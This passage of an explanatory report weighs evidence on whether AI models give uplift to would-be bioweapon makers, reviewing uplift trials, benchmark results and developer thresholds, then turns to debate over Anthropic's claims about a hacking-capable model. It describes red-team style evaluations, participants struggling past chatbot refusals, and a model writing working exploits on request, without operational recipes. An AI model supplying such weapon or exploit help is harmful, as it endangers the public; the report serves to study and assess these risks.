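The model that helps a little at every stage is more than three times as dangerous as the one that nearly perfects a single stage. Its effect would also be harder to detect in an experiment. Reliably detecting a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 would take about 200 people in each group. The largest laboratory trial of its kind, reported in early 2026 in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, had 153 people in total.

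The skeptics would object to the second row of the table. They think search engines have already made success at the information stage almost certain. If the probability of success there starts at 0.9 rather than 0.1, a perfect chatbot can raise it only to 1, which increases the attacker's overall chance by 11%. The bottleneck argument therefore depends on both the information having been easy to get before chatbots arrived and AI doing little for the other four stages. If AI helps substantially with those stages, it could still raise the attacker's overall chance a lot, even if the information was already easy to get.

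When every stage must succeed, the chances multiply. If AI raises the chance of success at one stage from 0.1 to 0.9, overall success becomes nine times as likely, however hard the other stages are. Bottlenecks at those stages keep the total risk low, but they don't make AI's share of it small. The citation auditor's argument that a perfect tutor can remove only 0.1% of the difficulty works only if difficulties add up like hours of work.

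The figures are only illustrative, because real attackers can retry a stage that fails, and someone who is good at one kind of laboratory work is probably good at the next. Luca Righetti used historical cases and expert estimates to build a more realistic version in GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. He assumed that AI lets an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Most of the inputs are educated guesses, but Righetti, too, gets a large increase by assuming that AI helps at more than one stage.

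### Troubleshooting and the meaning of "tacit"

The most direct reply to the skeptics is that models have become good at diagnosing failed experiments, a skill that experienced biologists often have and that people used to consider tacit. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, found that every leading model the institute tested now beats PhD-level experts on written troubleshooting questions. In mid-2025, models also overtook the experts on questions that include images, such as photographs of petri dishes.

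Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer that results like these shocked his team at first. He came to think that people call such knowledge tacit because nobody can keep so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience to connect them. A language model can handle that many facts without the experience. If he is right, some of the skill that skeptics count as a barrier is really a very large amount of information, which a model could supply.

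Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would say that defining tacit knowledge as the ability to diagnose a failed experiment is too narrow, because it also includes a team's physical habits and shared knowledge. This seems right, but it is a weaker position than skeptics could have taken five years ago, when they could have listed troubleshooting among the things that no written source would ever provide. That list is now shorter and consists increasingly of manual skills.

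The evidence that good answers lead to good laboratory work is much weaker. The AI Security Institute reports that non-experts who used a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. That figure measures writing, and a ratio of odds sounds larger than the difference in success rates. If 30% of the internet group had written a workable protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean 67% of the other group had, a little more than twice the share. The institute also says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more did better. The model may have helped them, or diligent people may both ask more questions and take more care. In Active Site's trial, heavy users did no better than light users, and access to AI made no significant difference to whether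 participants finished the core tasks.

In a RAND Corporation paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further and argue that trusting tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The case suggests that practical skill doesn't always require a teacher, but it is a weaker guide to biology, because the ingredients of a bomb don't die, mutate or get contaminated by other organisms, which are the difficulties Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's witnesses complained about.

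Machines may eventually take over some of the handwork. Lalitha Sundaram, a biosecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, calls the move from computer to laboratory "a significant pinch point" and doubts that a chatbot's instructions would be enough to produce a usable weapon. But she points out that biologists are working hard to standardize and automate their experiments, for good reasons unrelated to weapons, and that their success might weaken this barrier. Customers of "cloud labs" can already have robots run experiments for them. According to Transformer, much of the relevant work still has too many steps to be fully automated.

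### People who already have some training

The debate has mostly been about novices, and several biosecurity researchers think this focus is a mistake. Richard Moulange, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, argued in an interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers organization 80,000 Hours that the real danger comes from "mid-tier actors", who have some expertise but not the resources of a state. Most of the experts Transformer interviewed were also more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices.

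The five-stage example shows why. A trained microbiologist with a 0.5 chance of success at each of three laboratory stages and 0.1 at each of the other two has a 125 in 100,000 chance of completing all five, compared with the novice's 1 in 100,000. If AI tripled both people's chances at the two stages where the microbiologist is weak, each would become nine times as likely to succeed. The novice's chance would rise to 9 in 100,000 and the microbiologist's to 1,125 in 100,000. An experiment that measured only the multiple would show the same uplift for both.

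The argument about bad advice is also weaker for trained people, who can reject the worst suggestions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems, but she says they would still have to check everything in the lab. Anthropic's tests support her view, at least for now. *Bio hazards* reports that Anthropic's models helped PhD-level biologists work faster and write better protocols than colleagues who had only the internet, but every protocol contained an error that would have made it fail.

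Few trained people want to carry out biological attacks, which is somewhat reassuring. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine a year, yet such attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon". But the US Justice Department concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

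### Biological design tools

The AI involved includes biological design tools as well as chatbots. These tools are specialized programs, usually trained on protein or genetic sequences, that predict what a molecule will look like or propose new ones. The most famous, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 50 experts, says that chatbots may lower the barriers for more people, while design tools may let skilled people do more than they otherwise could. The worry about design tools is that someone could use them to create a pathogen worse than those in nature.

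These tools are close to useless for a beginner. Transformer's reporter, who has a PhD in neuroscience, looked up a protein in AlphaFold's database and understood little of the results. Peppin and colleagues thought the tools were limited even for experts. AlphaFold did not account for conditions such as acidity and temperature, and the data needed to train better tools were expensive and scattered. The US National Academies reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. According to Sundaram's summary of their report, AI could already help design toxins and other molecules, but it could not design or modify a whole virus, and nobody knew of data that would make this possible.

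Part of that verdict quickly became outdated. Moulange told 80,000 Hours that scientists can now design small organisms that do some things better than anything found in nature. Professional laboratories did this, so it doesn't refute the skeptics' point about physical work. But the bottleneck argument is about who can make a weapon, much more than how dangerous a capable team's weapon would be.

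The distinction between the two kinds of AI is also fading. A chatbot that works as an agent can run a design tool for its user and explain the results in plain English. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in July 2026 that the combination may have capabilities that testers would miss by examining each part alone. In October the AI Security Institute published a study of whether coding agents can rebuild a biological tool from the scientific paper describing it. If they can reliably, restricting who may download the tool will achieve less.

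### What the companies' tests leave out

AI companies test their models for biological risk before releasing them, but the published results don't settle how dangerous the models are. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biological testing that eight developers had published as of June 2025. They work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Four developers had published none. The others relied heavily on question-and-answer tests, and models had already reached the top of nearly all the public ones. Ho and Berg wrote that although a low score on such a test is good evidence that a model is harmless, a high score could mean almost anything.

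They found that high scores on tests such as virology exams leave two of the skeptics' objections unanswered. First, multiple-choice questions can't measure manual skill. Second, making a biological weapon requires access to a laboratory, which virologists describe as expensive to set up and hard to acquire without attracting attention.

Ho and Berg did not side with the skeptics, however. They noted that virologists who discuss the risk don't seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles, and that many people already have access to a laboratory. *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts that in 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a box of test tubes into the White House. The tubes held ingredients that could have started a pandemic if someone had assembled them correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. Casagrande had shown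 that an expert could get the ingredients, but the skeptics' case rests on the difficulty of assembling them.

Ho and Berg concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still found Anthropic largely right to tighten its protections, because the tests couldn't rule out the possibility either. They wanted experiments in real laboratories, but warned that even those could mislead. Such trials may overstate the danger by giving participants a working laboratory, which removes an obstacle a real attacker would face, or understate it by lasting only a few weeks and using volunteers who have no great reason to persist.

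The last stages of the chain are even harder to study. *Bio hazards* reports that no study has examined whether AI could help someone sustain production long enough to make a weapon at scale. A researcher who built weapon components to find out would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention.

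## What the biological uplift experiments found and how skeptics read them

In the first controlled experiments on biological uplift, people with a chatbot did about as well as people who had only the internet. By 2025 chatbots were helping novices a great deal with written tasks, but the one large trial in a real laboratory found no clear benefit. Skeptics tend to cite the laboratory trial, while their opponents tend to cite the results on written tasks. Both sides have claimed more than the evidence supports, partly because most of the experiments were small.

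### The null results of 2024

For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (January 2024), Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND had 12 teams of three people plan a biological attack on paper. All the teams had the internet, four also had a chatbot, and another four had a different chatbot. Experts then judged how workable the plans were. Teams with the first chatbot scored slightly below those with only the internet, and teams with the second scored slightly above, but neither difference was statistically significant. Even the plans written with a chatbot's help had major flaws.

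Each condition had four teams, so one unusually good team could have changed the ranking. The chatbots were public versions with their safeguards on, and participants had trouble getting past refusals that an attacker with a modified open model would not have faced.

OpenAI's larger study, *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation* (2024), by Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues, tested 50 experts with PhDs and 50 students with some training in biology. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts' version was a research model that did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants answered questions about five stages of a biological attack, from the initial idea to release, and graders scored the answers out of 10. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness by 0.82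 for experts and 0.41 for students. After correcting for multiple tests, OpenAI found no statistically significant difference and concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift.

### Marcus against OpenAI's statistics

The press welcomed OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was not much use. Although Marcus is a deflationist about language models, he disagreed in his newsletter. He thought OpenAI had used the wrong test and that its data were worrying.

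Marcus's main complaint was about the Bonferroni correction. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm per test, a researcher who runs ten independent tests on things that make no difference has a 40% chance of getting at least one significant result by luck. The correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the ten would have to reach 0.5%. Marcus argued that this makes sense when researchers search many measures for any effect, but not when a study has one obvious question, which here is whether a language model makes people more accurate. A single test of the experts' overall accuracy would have been significant, as OpenAI's own footnote implied.

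Marcus is mostly right about this. OpenAI could have named overall accuracy as its main outcome in advance and tested it once, which would have required no correction for multiple tests. It is less clear that anyone should choose that test after seeing the results, since the experts' gain in accuracy was the largest of the four. Marcus seems to have recognized this problem, because he asked for the study to be repeated with more experts and a single preregistered test.

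He is also right that a null result in a study this small shows very little. With 25 people per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual scores vary). If the experts' scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the study could reliably detect only a gain of about 1.6 points or more from GPT-4. It would usually have missed a true gain of 0.88 points, which Marcus reasonably called "a lot".

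His own use of the numbers is less careful than this. OpenAI had counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task, and Marcus pointed out that on one task, formulation, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 passed, against 1 of 25 without it. He wrote that, on one interpretation, the experts with GPT-4 were four times more likely to succeed. But Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.35, meaning that a split at least this lopsided would occur about a third of the time if GPT-4 made no difference. If one fewer person had passed in the first group and one more in the second, "four times" would have become one and a half. Marcus had also called the 8-point cutoff arbitrary a few paragraphs earlier, and he chose formulation from five tasks after seeing the results, which the Bonferroni correction is supposed to discourage.

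He also pointed out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks. The chance of five coins all landing tails is 1 in 32, he wrote, so the result was significant even by that crude measure. But the comparison only works if the five results were independent, and they were not, because the same 50 people did every task. If the 25 experts with GPT-4 were slightly better biologists, they would probably have led on most of the tasks without any help.

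The data show a plausible benefit to experts, but the study was too small to confirm it, so neither OpenAI's reassurance nor Marcus's alarm follows. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, so the episode is now useful mainly as a lesson in how to read a null result.

### Large gains on written tasks

By early 2025 the results looked different. Anthropic gave novices two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored about 25%, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored about 63%, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025). Anthropic reported this as a 2.53-fold uplift, and the result contributed to its decision to put stronger protections on the model.

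The figure is a ratio of marks. A plan that earns two and a half times the marks isn't two and a half times as likely to work, because a single mistake can ruin an otherwise good plan. In an earlier round of tests, Anthropic found that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025, evaluates models on their own, without human users. Its questions cover practical problems in a virology laboratory, and some include images. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker gets credit only for picking out all the true ones and no others. Random guessing would succeed 1 time in 16 on a question with four statements and about 1 time in 1,000 on one with ten. Expert virologists, who could use the internet and answered questions in their own specialties, averaged about 22%. OpenAI's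 o3 scored about 44% and beat 94% of the experts.

A virologist had written each question and included the relevant details, so the result did not show that a beginner could get the same answers from the model.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices tasks from eight biology benchmarks. Most of the researchers worked at the data company Scale AI or at SecureBio. Some participants could use only the internet, while the others also had several leading models from early and mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it was released, Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

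The novices with AI did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test they scored 27.7%, against 5.1% for those without AI and 22.2% for the experts. On a similar test about human pathogens, the three scores were 41.3%, 10.4% and 31.0%. On a molecular biology test the experts scored higher than the novices with AI, 32.5% to 25.3%.

Zhang and colleagues reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate overall. The interval given for this figure, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio, which again sounds larger than the change in success rates. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, making it roughly 3.4 times as high. The gain is still large, but readers who take the 4.16 figure literally will overestimate it.

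The virology result also comes from only ten of the 57 participants, who each answered many questions. These ten, who had no science background, answered the short questions on six of the benchmarks, with AI on some tasks and without it on others. The design is sensible because it compares each person's performance with and without AI. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each. The comparison with experts is uneven too, because the experts had a limit of 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had what the researchers call ample time.

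The one benchmark without a gain was a long virus design exercise, where novices with AI scored 53.4% and those without it 58.2%. Everyone had been given the key scientific paper, which Zhang and colleagues think made the exercise a test of interpreting the literature rather than finding it. If so, the result fits the skeptics' view that a chatbot is mostly a better search engine. However, the experimenters had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help.

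A skeptical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, makes two further objections. The first is that 17% is still a low score, which is true, but the experts also scored low on these tests. The second concerns the finding that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. The post argues that most of the tasks were too harmless to trigger a safeguard. Its author drafted it with a chatbot and overstates the point, since questions about growing viruses are not harmless. The objection is still a good one, because participants who never met a refusal don't provide evidence that refusals fail.

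The models often did better without the novices, which was perhaps the most surprising result. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, nearly twice what the novices scored with its help. Most of the novices tried to check the models' answers, and about half were unsure what to do when two models disagreed, so they probably rejected many correct answers.

### The laboratory trial

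Unlike the studies above, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a laboratory. The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' extra safety filters switched off. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using chatbots before learning which group they were in.

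The participants came in five days a week for eight weeks, for up to 156 hours. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions and no teacher. They had to work out a procedure for each task and choose the right materials from an inventory that also listed useless ones. Three tasks made up the core sequence: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together they model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

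Four people with AI completed all three core tasks, and five people without it did.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
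| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

None of the differences is statistically significant, though cell culture comes close. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gain in cell culture was significant, with 51 of 64 succeeding with AI and 40 of 64 without. But Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, and this result would not have remained significant if they had. The case differs from OpenAI's study, where Marcus argued against a correction, because that study had an overall measure that a single test could have covered, whereas cell culture is one task out of five.

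The people with AI also got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. The AI group finished cell culture about six days sooner. A chatbot that helps more people start and get further may eventually help more of them finish, but this is unknown because the trial stopped after eight weeks.

### What nine successes can rule out

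The trial's 95% interval for the core sequence runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. With 5 successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for the difference to be statistically significant. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

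The trial is more informative when its result is given in percentage points. The interval runs from 9.9 points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. The researchers planned the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. The specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting events) surveyed beforehand expected 12% and 27%. Both forecasts imply a gain of at least 15 points, which the trial makes very unlikely. Unlike most null results, this one is strong evidence against what informed people expected, in this case of mid-2025 models.

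Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimate that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The estimate for the core sequence is 1.32. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. It is still a better summary than "no effect", because the results as a whole most likely reflect a modest benefit.

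Even modest help from AI could matter when the possible harm is a pandemic. A skeptic who cites "4 against 5" as proof that AI doesn't help would be repeating the mistake OpenAI made in 2024.

The internet group's results are also awkward for skeptics because more than half of these beginners kept human cells alive through the whole task with no teacher and no AI. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be difficult because it relies on sterile technique and an eye for healthy cells, which people usually learn from a mentor. Five of the 76 completed the whole core sequence. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational lab skills, so a novice's inexperience is weak protection. The trial gives this argument some support, but its participants had an easier task than an attacker would.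 They were given a laboratory and materials, worked on a simplified DNA task and never had to combine the steps into one project.

### Bad hands or bad advice

Many people took the gap between written test results and laboratory results as evidence that tacit knowledge matters. The participants' reports fit this view. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, and the AI group became less confident between weeks two and eight that the models were helping.

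A later study of the chat records gives a different explanation for at least one task. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND from November, looked at DNA assembly, the only task on which the AI group did worse. Before starting any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, which is a computational problem that requires no manual skill.

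The original analysis found that 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who ordered materials ordered the right ones. Only 12 of them succeeded, so the problem seemed to be their hands-on lab skills. But many had ordered wrong pieces along with the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that 27 people had used the wrong pieces in their final attempt and another 4 had used the wrong method. Only 29 had a design that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

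Of the 48 people who ordered materials and failed, 31 had a faulty design and at most 17 failed because of lab work alone. If everyone who ordered materials had started from a correct design and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% in the internet group. This estimate is optimistic because the people who chose correctly were probably better at lab work too. It also corrects designs only for the AI group, although the internet group ordered the right materials at a similar rate and may have made many of the same mistakes.

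Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and were much worse at handling badly written questions. This partly supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's warning that novices would follow bad advice because they couldn't recognize it. But newer models can remove that barrier, so skeptics can't assume, at least for DNA assembly, that the next trial will find what the last one did.

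### The objections from both sides

Skeptics object first that written tests are not laboratory work, and the evidence for this is good. Novices in the Scale AI study and in the laboratory study used many of the same models in the same year. AI more than tripled novices' accuracy on the written tests but made no significant difference to whether novices in the laboratory finished their work. A forecast of laboratory success based on the written scores would have been badly wrong, and the forecasts experts made were also badly wrong.

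Written tests are also running out of questions that tell strong models apart. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study from August, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) estimated how difficult each question is and how well it separates better models from worse ones. Many of the tasks no longer provide any information about which models are better. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which researchers think are the most relevant to real risks, but whether those gains carry over to laboratory work remains an open question.

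Another complaint is that developers test their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic designed and reported their own trials, and outsiders cannot repeat a trial whose questions and marking scheme are secret. The companies have a good reason for secrecy, since a detailed marking scheme for attack plans would help an attacker, but readers then have to trust a company about its own product. A company might understate a danger to get a model released, or exaggerate it to make the model sound powerful. Marcus thought OpenAI had understated the danger, probably by accident.

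The laboratory trial is much less open to this objection. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the work began, kept the assessors from knowing who had AI, and published their code. The Frontier Model Forum, which the AI companies fund, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

People who worry more about the risk object that the samples are small, which is true of nearly every study here. But a small sample weakens the evidence for either side, because it makes a null result uninformative and a large positive result from a handful of volunteers less reliable. A ten-person laboratory pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) found signs of a benefit from AI that were not statistically significant, and it is hard to do anything with such a result except run a bigger trial.

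The objection that the models are out of date is stronger. Luca Righetti, who helped run the laboratory trial, wrote for the evaluation group METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out while it was under way. The results appeared six months after the last session, and by December 2026 they described models more than a year old. No trial that takes a year to organize can keep up with new releases. Righetti suggests running one about every six months and using the results to check the quicker written tests. He puts the cost of the first trial at $1.9 million, similar to the cost of building a leading biology benchmark, and says people who can run one are harder to find than the money.

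The participants may also have been poor users of AI. They had only four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with a dish of cells. Righetti thinks the trial may have underestimated what a more practiced person could do. The free laboratory biases the estimate upward, as Ho and Berg had warned, and Righetti says we don't yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

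Repeating the trial with current models would settle more of this than further argument. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, has said it is committed to repeating it, but no second set of results had appeared by early December 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a repeat showed a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. They evidently think that a large gain in novices' laboratory skill would remove only some of the obstacles. Their estimates of the risk also moved closer together after they saw the 2025 results and each other's forecasts, which is a good argument for running the experiment again.

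### Where developers draw the line

Developers have had to act without waiting for these trials. Their safety policies set thresholds, levels of ability at which they have promised stronger protections. Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with existing chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons.

Until about 2025, a company could argue that its model was below the lower threshold because experts still beat it on written tests. As METR points out, companies lost that argument once models overtook the experts, and they had no quick alternative. This is why Anthropic and OpenAI took precautions with Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent in 2025. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold as well.

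Skeptics can fairly say that none of these decisions measures the danger, but calling them hype would be unreasonable because the companies mostly described them as precautions. The only large laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025 and could not rule out that even those doubled the success rate. A company that removed protections from a much stronger model because of this trial would be taking a serious risk on very little evidence.

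In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. That judgment is mainly about skilled people, for whom the evidence differs from that on novices. Marcus suspected in 2024 that experts gained more than beginners, and Anthropic's later trials have found clear gains for experts. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that biologists with PhDs scored 1.97 times as high on a virus reconstruction exercise with the model as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial that Anthropic reported with Claude Mythos Preview, biologists planning a catastrophic attack averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without, and none of their plans was fully workable.

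All of that was on paper, and nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of what AI does for trained biologists. Righetti expects such a trial to be substantially harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in "Fable and Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below the higher threshold, but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would give advance warning if a later model made a sudden jump.

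## What skeptics say about AI that finds software flaws

Testing whether an AI model can attack software is much easier than testing whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers can run an exploit to see if it works, so they don't have to recruit 153 novices and equip a laboratory for the summer. Yet when Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it had a model too good at hacking to release, deflationists and security experts disagreed about how much of this to believe.

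### What Anthropic announced

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organizations, including Microsoft and Apple, so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers got a similar model.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) presented Anthropic's evidence in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They wrote that the model, when a user told it to, could find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) in every major operating system and web browser. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers had repeatedly tested with malformed files for much of that time. It also found a flaw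 in the operating system FreeBSD that let anyone on the internet take over certain servers, and it wrote a working exploit with no human help after the first request.

The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but, as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

Carlini and colleagues also compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic already sold. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did it 181 times. Most relevant to misuse, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a complete one the next morning. Carlini and colleagues did not say how often such requests failed.

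The model could not break into Linux remotely, even after several thousand scans, because Linux has several layers of defense.

Outsiders could check very little of this, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic would not describe them. It instead published hashes, which are short fingerprints of documents. A hash lets Anthropic prove later that it had a certain file in April, but it doesn't reveal the file's contents, and Carlini and colleagues admit in a footnote that the files could be empty.

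### An easy target and an old skill

The next day, Marcus wrote in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that "to a certain degree" he felt the public had been played. His first reason was that Anthropic had run the Firefox test with sandboxing turned off. A browser's sandbox confines a web page's code so that a flaw in one tab does not give an attacker control of the whole computer.

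He was right about the test, and Anthropic had made the same point in a footnote. The target imitated one part of Firefox, without the process sandbox or the browser's other layers of defense, so the 181 exploits did not directly threaten Firefox users. As the number spread, people left out the footnote. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Against credulous AI hype* criticizes Rob Wiblin for repeating, without mentioning the missing defenses, that Mythos could turn a Firefox flaw into something really bad 72% of the time.

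The target had no sandbox, which made it easier to attack, so both models' scores overstate the danger. But Opus 4.6 attacked the same target and succeeded only twice, so the missing sandbox can't explain why the other model's score was 90 times as high.

Marcus also thought Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued this at greater length in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* He cited a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of the known vulnerabilities that researchers gave it, and noted that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with more than 500 zero-days. Newport was right that AI models could already find flaws. A month before the Mythos announcement, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in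 Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high-severity.

He judged Mythos's improvement by a standard cybersecurity benchmark, on which it scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. He called this solid incremental progress, which is fair, although the failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. But he also suggested that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a handful of benchmarks. He played down the Firefox result by citing Philo Groves, a security researcher, who had noted that the test disabled common defenses and that the attack built on what Opus had already found. Neither point explains why Mythos did better than Opus 4.6, which had started from the same flaws.

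LeCun was blunter, writing on X that "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion", according to Ziyauddin (2026). His usual argument about the physical world does not support this dismissal, because finding software flaws happens entirely in code.

### The missing denominators

Other critics objected mainly to what Anthropic's announcement left out. The best known is Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard's Kennedy School. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and David Lie called the announcement a "highlight reel" and asked how often Mythos had flagged code that was fine. Anthropic had said that human experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89% of 198 reports. But Anthropic had chosen which reports to send for review, so the figure is weak evidence about the model's unfiltered output.

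Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, also notes in the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* that Anthropic did not compare Mythos with existing automated security tools. She thinks withholding the model, even from independent testers, made Anthropic look responsible while preventing experts from checking its claims.

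The FFmpeg flaw is a partial answer to her point about tools, since fuzzers had missed it for years. But one such flaw doesn't show how many flaws Mythos misses, or what a fuzzer would have found for the same money. A proper comparison would run both on the same programs with the same budget, and Anthropic's announcement didn't include one.

Schneier (2026), in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called the launch "very much a PR play" but said a few paragraphs later that the people panicking about it were correct about the problem, whatever the exact timing. He is not a deflationist about this danger, and skeptics who quote only the first remark omit the one that matters more for misuse.

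### AISLE's experiment

Marcus's second reason was that models anyone can download could already do much of what Mythos did. Nearly everyone who says this relies on a single experiment by AISLE, a security company with its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws. Newport cited the experiment as if it were several. He listed a finding by the head of the AI company Hugging Face, a similar one by AISLE's Stanislav Fort, and Schneier's agreement. A reader pointed out under Newport's post that the Hugging Face executive was quoting Fort's experiment. Schneier also cited it in his posts that month.

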